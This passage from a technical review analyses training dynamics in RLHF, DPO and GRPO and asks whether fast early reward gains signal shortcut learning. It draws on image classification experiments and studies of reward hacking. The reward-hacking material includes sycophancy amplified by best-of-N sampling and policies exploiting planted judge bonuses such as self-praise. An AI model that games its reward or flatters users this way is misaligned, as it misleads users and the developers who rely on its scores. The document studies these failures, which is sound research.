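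*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the covariance argument to agreement with users who are wrong. The researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then used best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others, as the covariance argument predicts.

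They also proved an exact formula for larger λ, in which the average of exp(λr) replaces the average reward. This average gives more weight to the highest scores as λ grows, so the direction of change can reverse. In an invented example, half of the responses agree with the user and half correct the user. Corrections always score 1. Agreeing responses score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 5. Agreement falls from 50% of responses to 40% by λ = 0.5, but reaches 97% by λ = 2. A developer who measured sycophancy directly early in this run would conclude that training was removing it.

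### Reward variance in experiments

The derivation links slope to variance through λ, while a developer sees training time. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a link for time as well. They analysed policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, in the limit of very small steps. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

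(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold reduction in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. Because the theorem sets only a lower limit on time, low variance guarantees slow progress, but progress can also be slow when variance is high. The limit applies to both the proxy reward and true quality, since a policy that barely changes can't improve by either measure.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models, after normalizing the rewards to a common scale. They used a separate, high-quality reward model as a stand-in for true quality. After one pass through the data, the initial reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and at 0.83 with the gain in true quality. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, but they are evidence against treating speed as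 a warning sign, because the rewards that rose faster generally brought larger gains in true quality.

One of the slow rewards ranked every pair of responses correctly. The researchers made it by shrinking the differences between the true scores while keeping their order, which reduced its variance to 0.11. The learned reward models made many ranking errors but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63, and they improved true quality faster. For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model even raised true quality more than training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26.

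But the same paper reports a counterexample from an experiment with publicly available reward models. RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance for every starting policy and the largest gain in proxy reward. It was inaccurate, however, and the gain did not carry over to true quality. Variance measures how widely a reward model's scores for the policy's responses differ, and scores can differ widely without reflecting true quality. A combination of variance and accuracy best predicted true gain after one pass, with a correlation of 0.94.

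### What sets the early slope in DPO

DPO learns from stored pairs, so the variance of rewards among the policy's own responses doesn't determine how fast the reward margin grows. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out what does, for a simple log-linear policy:

π_θ(y | x) ∝ exp(θ · φ(x, y))

Here φ lists a response's features and θ gives each one a weight. Some features are core and others are spurious, which is the paper's term for shortcut features. If μ is the average of φ for the chosen response minus φ for the rejected one, then the first gradient step changes the weights by

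η × (β/2) × μ

where η is the learning rate. Every feature with a non-zero average difference starts to gain weight at the first step, as Moya and colleagues point out for spurious features. Core features do the same. There is no initial period in which the policy learns only shortcuts.

After this step, the average reward margin is therefore η(β²/2) times the sum of the squared entries of μ. If a core feature has an average difference of 0.5 and a shortcut has one of 0.25, the shortcut accounts for 20% of the early margin (0.0625 out of 0.3125). If the two differences were swapped, the shortcut would account for 80%, and the margin would grow at the same speed.

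Developers can easily create large differences in surface features by accident. They often take the chosen responses from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weaker one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) warns that using only two models can introduce biases throughout the dataset, even when the stronger model is better. If the strong model used bullet points in 60% of its responses and the weak one in 20%, the average difference in bullet-point use would be 0.4, whatever the content.

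The early margin also depends on the units of φ. Doubling a feature's numerical size doubles its entry in μ and quadruples its contribution to the early margin. In a language model, the nearest equivalent of this size is how strongly the model's internal activity represents the feature, which pretraining largely determines.

Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, measured this in real models. They used DPO to teach Llama-2-7B to say whether it would make a given statement, with 500 statements that fitted a persona and 500 that did not. They defined *distinguishability* as the distance between the average internal representations of the two groups. For training that changes only the model's last layer, they proved an upper limit on how far the weights move that grows in proportion to both distinguishability and the number of steps. Of the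 five behaviours they trained, loss fell fastest for "subscribes to Buddhism" and slowest for "subscribes to average utilitarianism". The order was similar when they trained the whole model, and again with Mistral-7B.

The model learned one of these behaviours faster because its representations already separated the relevant statements more clearly, even though neither behaviour is a shortcut for the other. When Im and Li trained two behaviours together, the one with higher priority usually improved faster. Priority combines distinguishability with how well the two behaviours' updates align. DPO also pushed the two groups of representations further apart, so a model already trained with DPO learned reversed preferences faster than the original model did. Rapid early gains in a second round of preference training may therefore be partly due to the first round. Im and Li expect distinguishability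 to have similar effects in reinforcement learning but did not test this.

A shortcut can also enter DPO without affecting the first update. Moya and colleagues show that a policy generally ends up giving weight to a spurious feature if the feature's differences are correlated with those of a core feature, even when the spurious feature's average difference is zero. When that average is zero, the first update does not change the spurious feature's weight, which changes only after the core feature has begun to gain weight. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) makes the average style difference zero at the start by adding pairs that match in content and labeling them against the prevailing style. The paper acknowledges that style can still gain weight through correlation, and relies on keeping the policy close to its starting point.

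To find out how much of a margin comes from shortcuts, one needs pairs in which the core features are the same. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, write the margin on any pair as

β(θ̃_c · Δφ_c + θ̃_s · Δφ_s)

where θ̃ is the change in weights since the reference policy, Δφ is the difference in features, and c and s stand for core and spurious. On a *tie*, two equally good responses that differ only in spurious features, the first term is zero and the whole margin comes from the shortcut. The ordinary reward margin reports only the sum of the two terms.

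The researchers used ties to correct policies as well as to measure them. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend hotels, using data in which seven irrelevant fields, such as the building's age, correlated with which hotel was better. Then they added ties with randomly assigned winners and tested the model on data where the correlation was reversed. Accuracy was 74.6% with 500 ties chosen at random and 92.1% with the 500 ties on which a DPO-trained policy had the largest margins. In a second task, where safe responses usually had more emojis, the figures were 59.3% and 68.4%. The researchers planted the shortcut in both tasks, so they knew how to construct a tie. With natural preference data, someone would first have to decide which changes leave a response equally good.

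### What else changes the slope

λ marks a position on the idealized path, not training time. A run with a fixed β heads towards a single point on that path, λ = 1/β, and may take a different route to get there. Under natural policy gradient, λ equals the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps if each response has its own parameter and there is no KL penalty. Doubling the learning rate then doubles the early slope per step, and the policy passes through the same behaviours in half as many steps. However, natural policy gradient requires too much computation to use on large language models.

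Learning-rate warm-up changes the shape of the early reward curve. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) lists a PPO setup in which the learning rate rises linearly over the first 2,000 of 20,000 steps. After 200 steps, a policy trained this way has had the equivalent of only 10 steps at the full rate. Its reward curve starts almost flat and then steepens, which could easily be mistaken for the sudden discovery of a shortcut.

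Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies their variance by c², so with a fixed β, tripling the rewards makes the idealized curve nine times as steep. Part of this increase is only a change of units, but the larger rewards also outweigh the KL penalty and push the policy further. Adam, the optimizer that most developers use, largely cancels the size of the gradient, so the slope grows by a factor closer to c than c².

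GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation changes how much each prompt contributes to the early reward gain. A prompt's contribution to the early slope is proportional to its reward variance before the division, and roughly proportional to its standard deviation afterwards. If the answers to one prompt differ only in formatting, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the answers to another differ in correctness, with a standard deviation of 1, the division raises the formatting prompt's share of the slope from 1% to 9%. The division can also make the size of a bonus irrelevant. If one response in a group of eight gets a bonus from the reward model for some feature and the other seven have equal rewards, its normalized advantage is about 2.5 whether the bonus is 2 or 0.02.

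PPO and GRPO also clip their updates. With a common setting, the update stops pushing up the probability of a token in a well-rewarded response once that probability is 20% higher than when the policy sampled it. Within one batch, a token with a probability of 30% can rise to about 36%, and one with a probability of 0.1% can rise only to about 0.12%. Clipping therefore tends to slow the spread of rare behaviour in particular.

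A reward curve does not show the reward model, prompts, starting policy or optimizer settings. Comparing early slopes between two runs makes sense only if the runs share all of these, and even then a difference may not come from a shortcut.

### Where real training leaves the path

Ordinary gradient methods learn rare behaviour more slowly than the idealized path suggests. For a policy that chooses between two responses, one of which has probability p and earns a bonus of b, the reward initially grows at a rate of b² p(1 − p) on the idealized path. Plain gradient ascent with one adjustable parameter per response gives an initial rate of 2b² p²(1 − p)². With the same bonus, a response with a probability of 30% therefore adds reward faster at first than one with a probability of 0.1%, by a factor of about 210 on the idealized path and about 44,000 under gradient ascent.

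A language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so encouraging one bulleted answer also makes other bulleted answers more likely. A feature that many responses share can therefore spread faster than this calculation implies, in the same way that modes with large eigenvalues shrink faster.

Real runs also gain less reward than the theoretical limit for the distance they travel from the reference policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses the covariance formula to estimate the largest possible gain at each KL divergence, based only on samples from the starting model, with 10,000 responses per prompt. On a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-N sampling came close to this limit at every KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO remained well below it, even in the best runs from an extensive search over settings.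 Much of their movement away from the reference policy evidently did little to raise the reward. The formula √(2 × Var(r) × KL) is thus a poor guide to how much reward a PPO or GRPO run will gain, and a shallow curve may only mean that the optimizer is inefficient.

In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), ordinary PPO traced a hook on a plot of reward against KL divergence, because the policy first moved too far from the reference policy and then had to return. A variant called ABC, which assigns credit for the reward differently, earned more reward at almost every KL divergence. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes a "squeezing effect" in DPO, caused by the updates that lower the probability of rejected responses. When a rejected response is already unlikely, much of the probability it loses can go to whatever was already most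 likely under the model, regardless of its reward.

Finally, the idealized path accounts for every possible response, while a real policy learns only from the ones it samples. If a feature appears in 0.1% of responses, about 60% of batches of 512 responses don't contain it. In GRPO with groups of eight, fewer than 1% of groups contain it. Two runs with identical settings could therefore learn the same rare shortcut at quite different times, depending on when the policy samples the first few examples.

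## Supervised experiments on features learned early

Claim B, that the features networks learn fast are shortcuts, is hard to test on preference data because nobody knows for certain which features are shortcuts. Classification experiments avoid this problem. Researchers choose a feature such as colour or background, make it predict the label in the training images, and test the network on images where it doesn't. A drop in accuracy shows that the network relied on the shortcut.

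### One feature in two roles

A simple way to test claim B is to keep the images the same and change which attribute the network must identify. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning from Failure* with MNIST digits, coloured so that colour and digit matched in 99% of the training images. They also paired the objects in CIFAR-10 photographs with types of image corruption. For each dataset, they trained a separate network to identify each attribute, then tested both networks on images where the attributes were unrelated.

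| Images | What the network had to identify | Accuracy when the attributes matched in training | Accuracy when they were unrelated in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Digit | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Coloured digits | Colour | 99.97% | 100% |
| Corrupted photographs | Object | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Corrupted photographs | Corruption | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Colour is easier to learn than digit shape, whether the network has to identify the colour or the digit. Colour was a shortcut when the task was to name the digit, and it reduced the network's accuracy by almost half. When the task was to name the colour, colour was the core feature, and the misleading digits barely reduced accuracy.

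Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, found the same pattern with stacked images like the digit-and-photograph pairs above. The bottom image was the core feature, and the top image was a shortcut that always agreed with it. After training ResNet-18, a standard image network, the researchers blanked out the top image and measured accuracy on the bottom one. Accuracy was 99.0% with photographs above pictures of clothing, but 50.8%, no better than chance, with digits above the clothing. When the digits were the core feature and the photographs were the shortcut, accuracy was 99.5%. The network learned the digits easily in both cases, but this hurt accuracy only when the digits were the shortcut.

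In one of their experiments, the shortcut was a small white patch, which is even easier to learn than a digit. Accuracy on the digits averaged 69% and varied widely between runs, so an easier shortcut doesn't always displace the core feature completely.

These experiments support the claim that if a shortcut and a core feature both predict the label, a network tends to rely on whichever is easier for it. This claim is narrower than claim B. Someone who already knows that a dataset contains an easy shortcut and a hard core feature can conclude that the early gains come mostly from the shortcut, but the timing of the gains alone doesn't justify that conclusion.

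### What the overall curve hides

Nam and colleagues also plotted the training loss separately for images that matched the misleading correlation and images that went against it. When the correlation was harmful, the loss on the matching images quickly fell to near zero. The loss on the conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only after the network had fitted the matching ones. When the correlation was harmless, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

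The average of the two curves is much less informative. Suppose that 1% of the images conflict with the correlation, and that the loss starts at 2.3, the value for guessing evenly among ten classes. Suppose also that after some training, the loss on the fitting images is 0.1, while the loss on the conflicting images is 5 if the network has learned the shortcut and 0.1 if it has learned the core feature. The average loss is then 0.149 with the shortcut and 0.1 without it, a drop of 94% in one case and 96% in the other. A developer who saw only the average would see nearly the same steep curve in both cases.

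Murali and colleagues similarly report that plots of accuracy during training were not enough to detect the shortcuts in their medical image data. They recommend tracking how difficult each example is for the network.

### Prediction depth

They measure difficulty by *prediction depth*, which an earlier study introduced. To compute it, they record the activity of every layer of the network on a sample of training images. For a new image, they find the training images with the most similar activity at each layer and take a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which the result of the vote stops changing, so the first few layers can already classify an image with a low prediction depth. If the vote is nearly tied, as it often is early in training, the depth is undefined.

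The early layers of a network tend to learn easy features, and they settle sooner than the later layers. Murali and colleagues therefore proposed that a large group of images with low prediction depth, visible in the first epochs (passes through the training data), could reveal a harmful shortcut. They first added a white patch to images of Japanese handwritten characters, with the patch's position giving away the class. The patch reduced the mean prediction depth from 5.25 to 1.06. A network trained with the patches correctly classified only about 8% of characters without patches, compared with 98% for a network trained without them.

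They then studied chest X-rays. In two datasets, one for Covid-19 and one for pneumonia, the images of healthy and sick patients came mostly from different sources. Prediction depth had a very high peak in the first four layers, and heat maps showed that these layers responded to areas outside the lungs. A third dataset came from a single source, but many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat it. The network's AUC, the chance that it scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for patients without. Peaks at layers 4 and 40 were visible after the first epoch and barely changed afterwards.

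This is good evidence that developers can detect some harmful shortcuts early, but the researchers considered the task's difficulty as well as speed. They found the shallow peaks suspicious because diagnosing a collapsed lung is difficult even for radiologists, so a few early layers should not be able to do it. Ordinary MNIST digits, by contrast, have a mean prediction depth of only 2.2, and the easy feature is the digit itself. Interpreting a low depth therefore requires knowing roughly how hard the task should be. The researchers also chose X-ray datasets in which earlier work had already found shortcuts, so their results don't show how often a shallow peak would be a false alarm.

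### Methods that use early mistakes

Several training methods assume that the examples a network fits early contain a shortcut and the ones it gets wrong do not. Nam and colleagues' method, Learning from Failure, trains two networks at once. To reinforce what the first network learns early, it multiplies the usual gradient on each example by p^q, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. This gives relatively more weight to examples the network already fits well. If q is 0.5, an example with p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its gradient, while one with p = 0.04 keeps only 20%.

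The second network gives each example a weight of

loss of first network / (loss of first network + loss of second network)

An example gets a weight of 0.75 if the first network's loss on it is 3 and the second's is 1, and a weight of 0.2 if the losses are 0.1 and 0.4. When colour and digit matched in 99.5% of the training images, this method raised accuracy on images whose colour was unrelated to the digit from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which uses a label for the shortcut on every training example, reached 59.7%.

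Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a simpler procedure in *Just Train Twice*. They train a network for a limited number of steps, collect the training examples the network gets wrong, and then train a final network on data in which those examples appear many times. They tested this on two image datasets and two text datasets. In one text dataset, the network had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words were the shortcut. In the other, it had to recognize toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups were the shortcut. Just Train Twice raised accuracy on the group of examples where the network does worst (worst-group accuracy) by an average of 16.2 percentage points, which closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points.

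The method depends heavily on how many steps the first network trains for before its mistakes are collected. If it trains for too long, it may fit every example and leave no mistakes to collect. Liu and colleagues chose this number, along with other settings, by measuring worst-group accuracy on a small validation set in which people had labelled the shortcut. They found these labels essential. Users of the method therefore need to know what the shortcut is, even though they don't need to know which training examples contain it.

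### Why groups can separate early

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, worked out when early outputs will reveal a shortcut. They analysed a wide network with two layers, trained on squared error with a large number of examples. Each example is the sum of a core feature v_c, a spurious feature v_s and random noise, and all the features are at right angles to one another. Early in training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model, and the contributions of the two features to its output grow in proportion to

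core: t × ‖v_c‖² × (share of all examples that are in the class)

spurious: t × ‖v_s‖² × (share of all examples that are in the class and have the spurious feature − share that are in the other class and have it)

Here t is the number of training steps and ‖v‖ is the size of a feature. Suppose there are two equally large classes, and the spurious feature appears in 95% of one class and 5% of the other. The share is 0.5 for the core feature and 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45 for the spurious feature. If the two features are equally large, the core feature's contribution grows slightly faster. The spurious feature's contribution grows faster only if that feature is at least about 5% larger. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that networks learn shortcuts first, which agrees with the analysis of DPO by Moya and colleagues.

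Within one class, the core feature adds the same amount to every example's output, while the spurious feature pushes the majority and the minority in different directions. If the majority is much larger than the minority and the spurious feature is large enough compared with the noise, the outputs form separate groups. Yang and colleagues also proved that slightly later in training, when the linear approximation has converged, the spurious feature almost completely determines the output on majority examples if its noise-to-size ratio is much lower than the core feature's. This holds even if the core feature is more predictive.

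Their training method, SPARE, divides each class into clusters according to the network's outputs in the first or second epoch. It then samples more often from the small clusters. The table below gives their reported worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Water and land birds | 62.6% | 78.0% | 83.1% | 91.6% |
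| Hair colour of celebrities | 47.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| City and country cars | 28.4% | 34.0% | 55.8% | 76.9% |

The car images contain two shortcuts, the background and an object next to the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Just Train Twice reduced reliance on one but increased reliance on the other. According to Yang and colleagues, it identified too few of the minority examples, and the large weight these then needed amplified a weaker correlation among them. This could easily happen with preference data, where long answers may also be better formatted and more confident in tone.

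Yang and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. In a nine-class version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the network mistook many frogs for insects. The researchers inspected the clusters SPARE had formed by the eighth epoch and found that the network associated green leaves with insects. After they applied SPARE, accuracy on frogs in the minority group rose from 80.8% to 92.3%. They needed no shortcut labels to find this correlation, but a person still had to inspect the clusters and judge that green leaves should not count as evidence of an insect.

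### When the learning phases overlap

These methods may succeed largely because of the datasets they are tested on. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) argue that the usual benchmarks have shortcuts that are much easier to learn than their core features, so the network learns the shortcut well before the core feature. They built datasets in which they could control the difficulty of both. Each example was a list of +1s and −1s. One set of positions determined the core feature and a separate set determined the shortcut. They also chose the share λ of examples in which the two features agreed.

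In some datasets both features were *parities*, the product of all the values in a set. A network that uses all but one of the values can predict the product no better than chance. With a spurious parity of four values, a core parity of ten and λ = 0.9, the network learned the spurious feature in an early burst and the core feature later. Just Train Twice and SPARE both identified the minority examples well.

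In other datasets the features were *staircases*, which combine the first value, the product of the first two, the product of the first three and so on. A network can learn these one step at a time, which Qiu and colleagues consider closer to how networks learn features from real data. On these datasets the network learned the core and spurious features at the same time. The overlap between the examples each method selected and the true minority never exceeded 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. Retraining with more weight on the selected examples did not improve worst-group accuracy. The methods failed in the same way on stacked images when both halves were hard to classify.

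With staircases, the early rise in accuracy comes from both features, so a developer could not stop training at a point where the network has learned only the shortcut.

Qiu and colleagues also calculated how much a shortcut slows the learning of the core feature. Suppose that the network has already learned the best prediction it can make from the spurious feature alone, and it is trained with the logistic loss. When the features agree, the weight on an example's gradient is 1 − λ, and when they disagree, it is λ. Averaging over the two groups gives

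λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

Without the shortcut, the weight would be 0.5, so the shortcut reduces the core feature's gradient to a fraction 4λ(1 − λ) of its size, or 36% at λ = 0.9 and 4% at λ = 0.99. This is a form of gradient starvation, but the gradient reaches zero only if the correlation is perfect. In the experiments, the network eventually learned the core feature completely even at λ = 0.99.

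This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, whose networks never learned the complex features even though the simple one was only 95% accurate. A likely reason is that Qiu and colleagues supplied new examples throughout training, so their network could not memorize the exceptions as a network can when it sees the same examples repeatedly. When Qiu and colleagues limited the amount of data, slower learning of the core feature led to worse performance.

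When λ was high, the network kept a separate group of units that responded to the spurious feature, and their weights stayed large even after the network learned the core feature. These weights shrank during core feature learning when λ was about 0.6.

### Predictivity and availability

The speed at which a network learns a feature cannot by itself identify a shortcut, because that speed depends on two properties that can vary independently. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* calls them *predictivity*, how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, and *availability*, how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. The paper defines a shortcut as the more available but less predictive of two features. A feature that is both highly available and highly predictive is also learned easily, and by this definition may well be the core feature.

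The researchers generated data in which they could set how predictive and how available each feature was. The core feature predicted the label with a fixed accuracy of 90%. The shortcut was less predictive, but they made it more available by increasing its size in the input. They compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. The two features were correlated, so that classifier also made some use of the shortcut. The researchers counted only a network's reliance beyond that amount as shortcut bias.

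When the shortcut was available enough, networks relied on it more than on the more predictive feature. Linear models had little of this bias, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more. The same effect appeared in images containing a circle and a square, where each shape's colour helped predict the label. ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive.

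Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, connect availability to the eigenvalues that set the speed of learning in the linearized model described earlier. They assume that the data form clusters and that most of the data lies in clusters associated with the shortcut. For a linear network with cluster centres at right angles to one another, the eigenvalue of the feature that picks out a cluster is

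average variance within clusters + share of data in the cluster × squared distance of its centre from the origin

If the variance is 0.1 and all the centres are at distance 1, a cluster with 45% of the data has an eigenvalue of 0.55, and one with 5% has an eigenvalue of 0.15. The network learns the first feature almost four times as fast as the second. They also found that shortcuts in real images were less predictive but more available than core features.

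This explains why networks learn shortcuts fast when most of the data contains them, but that condition is an assumption of the model. The formula applies whether or not the large cluster comes from a shortcut. If most chosen answers in a preference dataset clustered together because they answered the question, the same formula would predict that the network quickly learns to recognize answers that do so.

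### From early learning to final behaviour

Even if early gains come from a shortcut, the finished network may not depend on it. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to predict whether a coloured digit was below five. The colour agreed with the label in 90% of the images. The networks learned colour quickly, and the digit became the dominant feature only later. Adding random noise to the images made the networks rely more on colour.

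They explain the change with a model from evolutionary game theory. Each training example is a player whose strategy is to push the network's weights towards either the core feature or the shortcut. A strategy spreads if it reduces the loss more than the other. In this model, if every update uses the whole dataset, all the players eventually adopt the shortcut strategy. If each update uses a small random batch, some batches contain many players with the core strategy, and under certain conditions that strategy takes over.

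The theory depends on strong assumptions, including that the network already contains separate parts for the two features and that the strategies are at right angles. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it does not exactly match real mini-batch training. In their experiment, a network trained with the full dataset as one batch and a network trained with batches of 128 both reached 100% training accuracy. After training, the gradients for individual images separated mainly by colour in the first network and by digit class in the second. Test accuracy was similar, at 97.10% and 98.06%, but the test images had the same colour correlation as the training images, so accuracy is weak evidence about reliance on colour. Smaller batches also led to less shortcut bias on a separate measure, which used pairs of images that matched in one feature and differed in the other. Two runs could therefore both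 begin by learning a shortcut but end up relying on it to different degrees because of a training setting such as batch size.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape through separate outputs, so the features did not compete to predict one label. They then measured how much of the variation in the networks' internal activity each feature explained, which is different from how much the networks relied on it. ResNets learned colour fastest and shape slowest, but shape explained the most variation by the end of training.

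This was an exception. In most of their experiments, the features that networks learned first also explained more of the internal activity, even after the networks had learned every feature equally well. Colour explained more of the activity in simple image networks without the skip connections of a ResNet, and in ResNets when the images contained three objects. The order of learning was only part of the reason. When the researchers taught a small network the hard feature first and then the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more of the activity.

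Lampinen and colleagues then trained new classifiers on top of these networks, using a label that an easy and a hard feature predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. This result is consistent with the earlier evidence that fine-tuned language models favour features that are easy to extract after pretraining.

### What carries over to preference training

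Reward models and DPO most closely match these experiments because they fit a fixed set of labelled comparisons. If a developer suspects a shortcut such as length, they can split the pairs into those where the longer answer won and those where the shorter one did. If the margin rises on the first group while it falls on the second, the model is learning length or something correlated with it. If it rises on both, length alone cannot explain the gains. The average margin over all pairs would combine the two groups, as the average loss did in the coloured-digit example.

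However, the strength of the correlation is likely to differ. In most of the image benchmarks, the shortcut agrees with the label in at least 95% of the training examples. If the longer answer won 60% of the comparisons, the core feature would keep 96% of its gradient under the formula from Qiu and colleagues. A network might therefore learn length early without learning anything else noticeably more slowly.

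Methods that give more weight to early mistakes are riskier with preference data. Nam and colleagues note that networks also tend to fit randomly labelled examples late. If a reward model still gets a comparison wrong after the first epoch, the reason might be that a short, correct answer beat a long, wrong one, or that the judge clicked the wrong button or had unusual taste. Giving more weight to conflicting examples helps in the benchmarks because nearly all of those examples have correct labels. With preferences, it could train the reward model on the judges' errors. Developers also have no validation set with labelled shortcuts unless they have already decided which features to look for.

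The comparison is weaker for PPO and GRPO, because the policy changes its own training data. In the supervised experiment, 95% of the waterbirds have water in the background however long the classifier trains. But once a policy uses bullet points in almost all its responses, they stop contributing to the slope of the reward curve, as in the worked cases above. The curve can flatten because the policy has little more to gain from a shortcut or from an easy, legitimate improvement.

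A biased reward model also removes the evidence that these experiments depend on. In the bird images, waterbirds on land still have the correct label, so a classifier that relies on the background gets them wrong and its loss on that group stays high. When the reward model favours agreement, agreeing succeeds on every group of training examples, so neither early mistakes nor separate reward curves for each group would expose the shortcut.

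## Preference-training experiments with known biases

When researchers plant a bias in the reward, they know how much of each response's reward comes from that bias, so they can separate real improvement from a learned shortcut.

### A judge with one planted bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL for this purpose. One language model scores each response against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should do. A second judge checks only whether the response has one planted feature. The policy trains on the combined score:

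biased score = clean score + α × b

The clean score ranges from 0 to 1, and b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The bonus size, α, is 0.5 in the main experiments.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to follow detailed instructions or answer health questions. In each run, they added a reward bonus for one of four features: particular words, a polite or blessing tone, self-praise, or a rigid three-part format. They ran each of the eight combinations of task and feature once.

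The "clean" score leaves out the planted bonus, but the first judge may have biases of its own. As a check, two of the researchers scored responses from 24 training steps by hand. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

To date the onset, Wang and colleagues tracked the average gap between the biased and clean scores. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of responses earn the bonus. They also used a text search to track the share of responses with a biased score of at least 0.99 that contain the feature. This share overstates how common the feature is among all responses, because a response with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to reach that threshold, while one without it needs 0.99.

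They smoothed both quantities over five steps. For each of the 12 pairs of thresholds (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 for the gap and 15, 20, 25 or 30% for the share), they found the first step at which both quantities reached their thresholds. The reported onset is the most frequent of these 12 candidates, and the range in the table runs from the earliest to the latest.

| Task | Planted feature | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Benchmark score after training |
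|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Instructions | Words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Tone | none | – | – |
| Health | Format | none | – | – |

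After onset, the biased score typically kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the two runs without an onset, the two scores did not diverge this way.

The shortcuts that emerged latest hurt benchmark scores the most. Without a planted bonus, training raised the health benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the instruction score from 31.7 to 33.3. Both self-praise runs, which had the latest onsets, ended well below the starting model, while the health runs with early onsets ended slightly above it.

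No run had begun to exploit its bonus by step 60. Little of the reward gained by then can have come from the shortcut, because even at onset the bonus adds only about 0.1, out of a possible 0.5, to the average score. In the self-praise runs, the policy trained for more than 450 steps before it began to exploit the shortcut, so a developer would not have found the shortcut in the first part of those reward curves.

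A steep early rise in reward could still be a warning sign if it tended to precede an onset. Wang and colleagues do not report whether reward rose faster early on in the six runs with an onset than in the two without. With only two runs in the second group, the comparison would be weak evidence. They used the six runs to test methods that locate the onset from training logs.

### Why some shortcuts appeared sooner

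Wang and colleagues propose that a policy discovers a shortcut sooner if the feature tends to occur in responses that also do the task well. They measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, counting a response as successful if its clean score was above 0.5:

odds ratio = odds of the feature among successful responses / odds of the feature among unsuccessful responses

The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). An odds ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in successful and unsuccessful responses. If 10% of unsuccessful responses contain self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 5.6% of successful ones do.

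Features with lower odds ratios generally had later onsets (rank correlation −0.83 across the six runs). The proposed explanation is that training on the clean score also reinforces features that tend to appear in good answers, and that it reinforces features that tend to appear in bad answers less, or discourages them.

The evidence for this is weaker than the correlation suggests. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with different bonuses and also computed the odds ratio over the first 30 steps:

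| Bonus (α) | Format, instructions: onset | Format: odds ratio over 60 / 30 steps | Words, health: onset | Words: odds ratio over 60 / 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 316 | 0.88 / 0.93 | 133 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 301 | 0.86 / 1.01 | 91 | 0.91 / 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 262 | 0.95 / 1.07 | 70 | 0.87 / 0.81 |

The planted words always had the earlier onset, so under the hypothesis they should always have the higher odds ratio. They do in only one of the six comparisons, the one with a bonus of 0.5 and a window of 60 steps. These figures don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the relationship holds for every bonus they tried.

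The odds ratio also ignores how common the feature is at the start. By the covariance formula for the idealized path, a feature in a fraction p of responses initially spreads at a rate of

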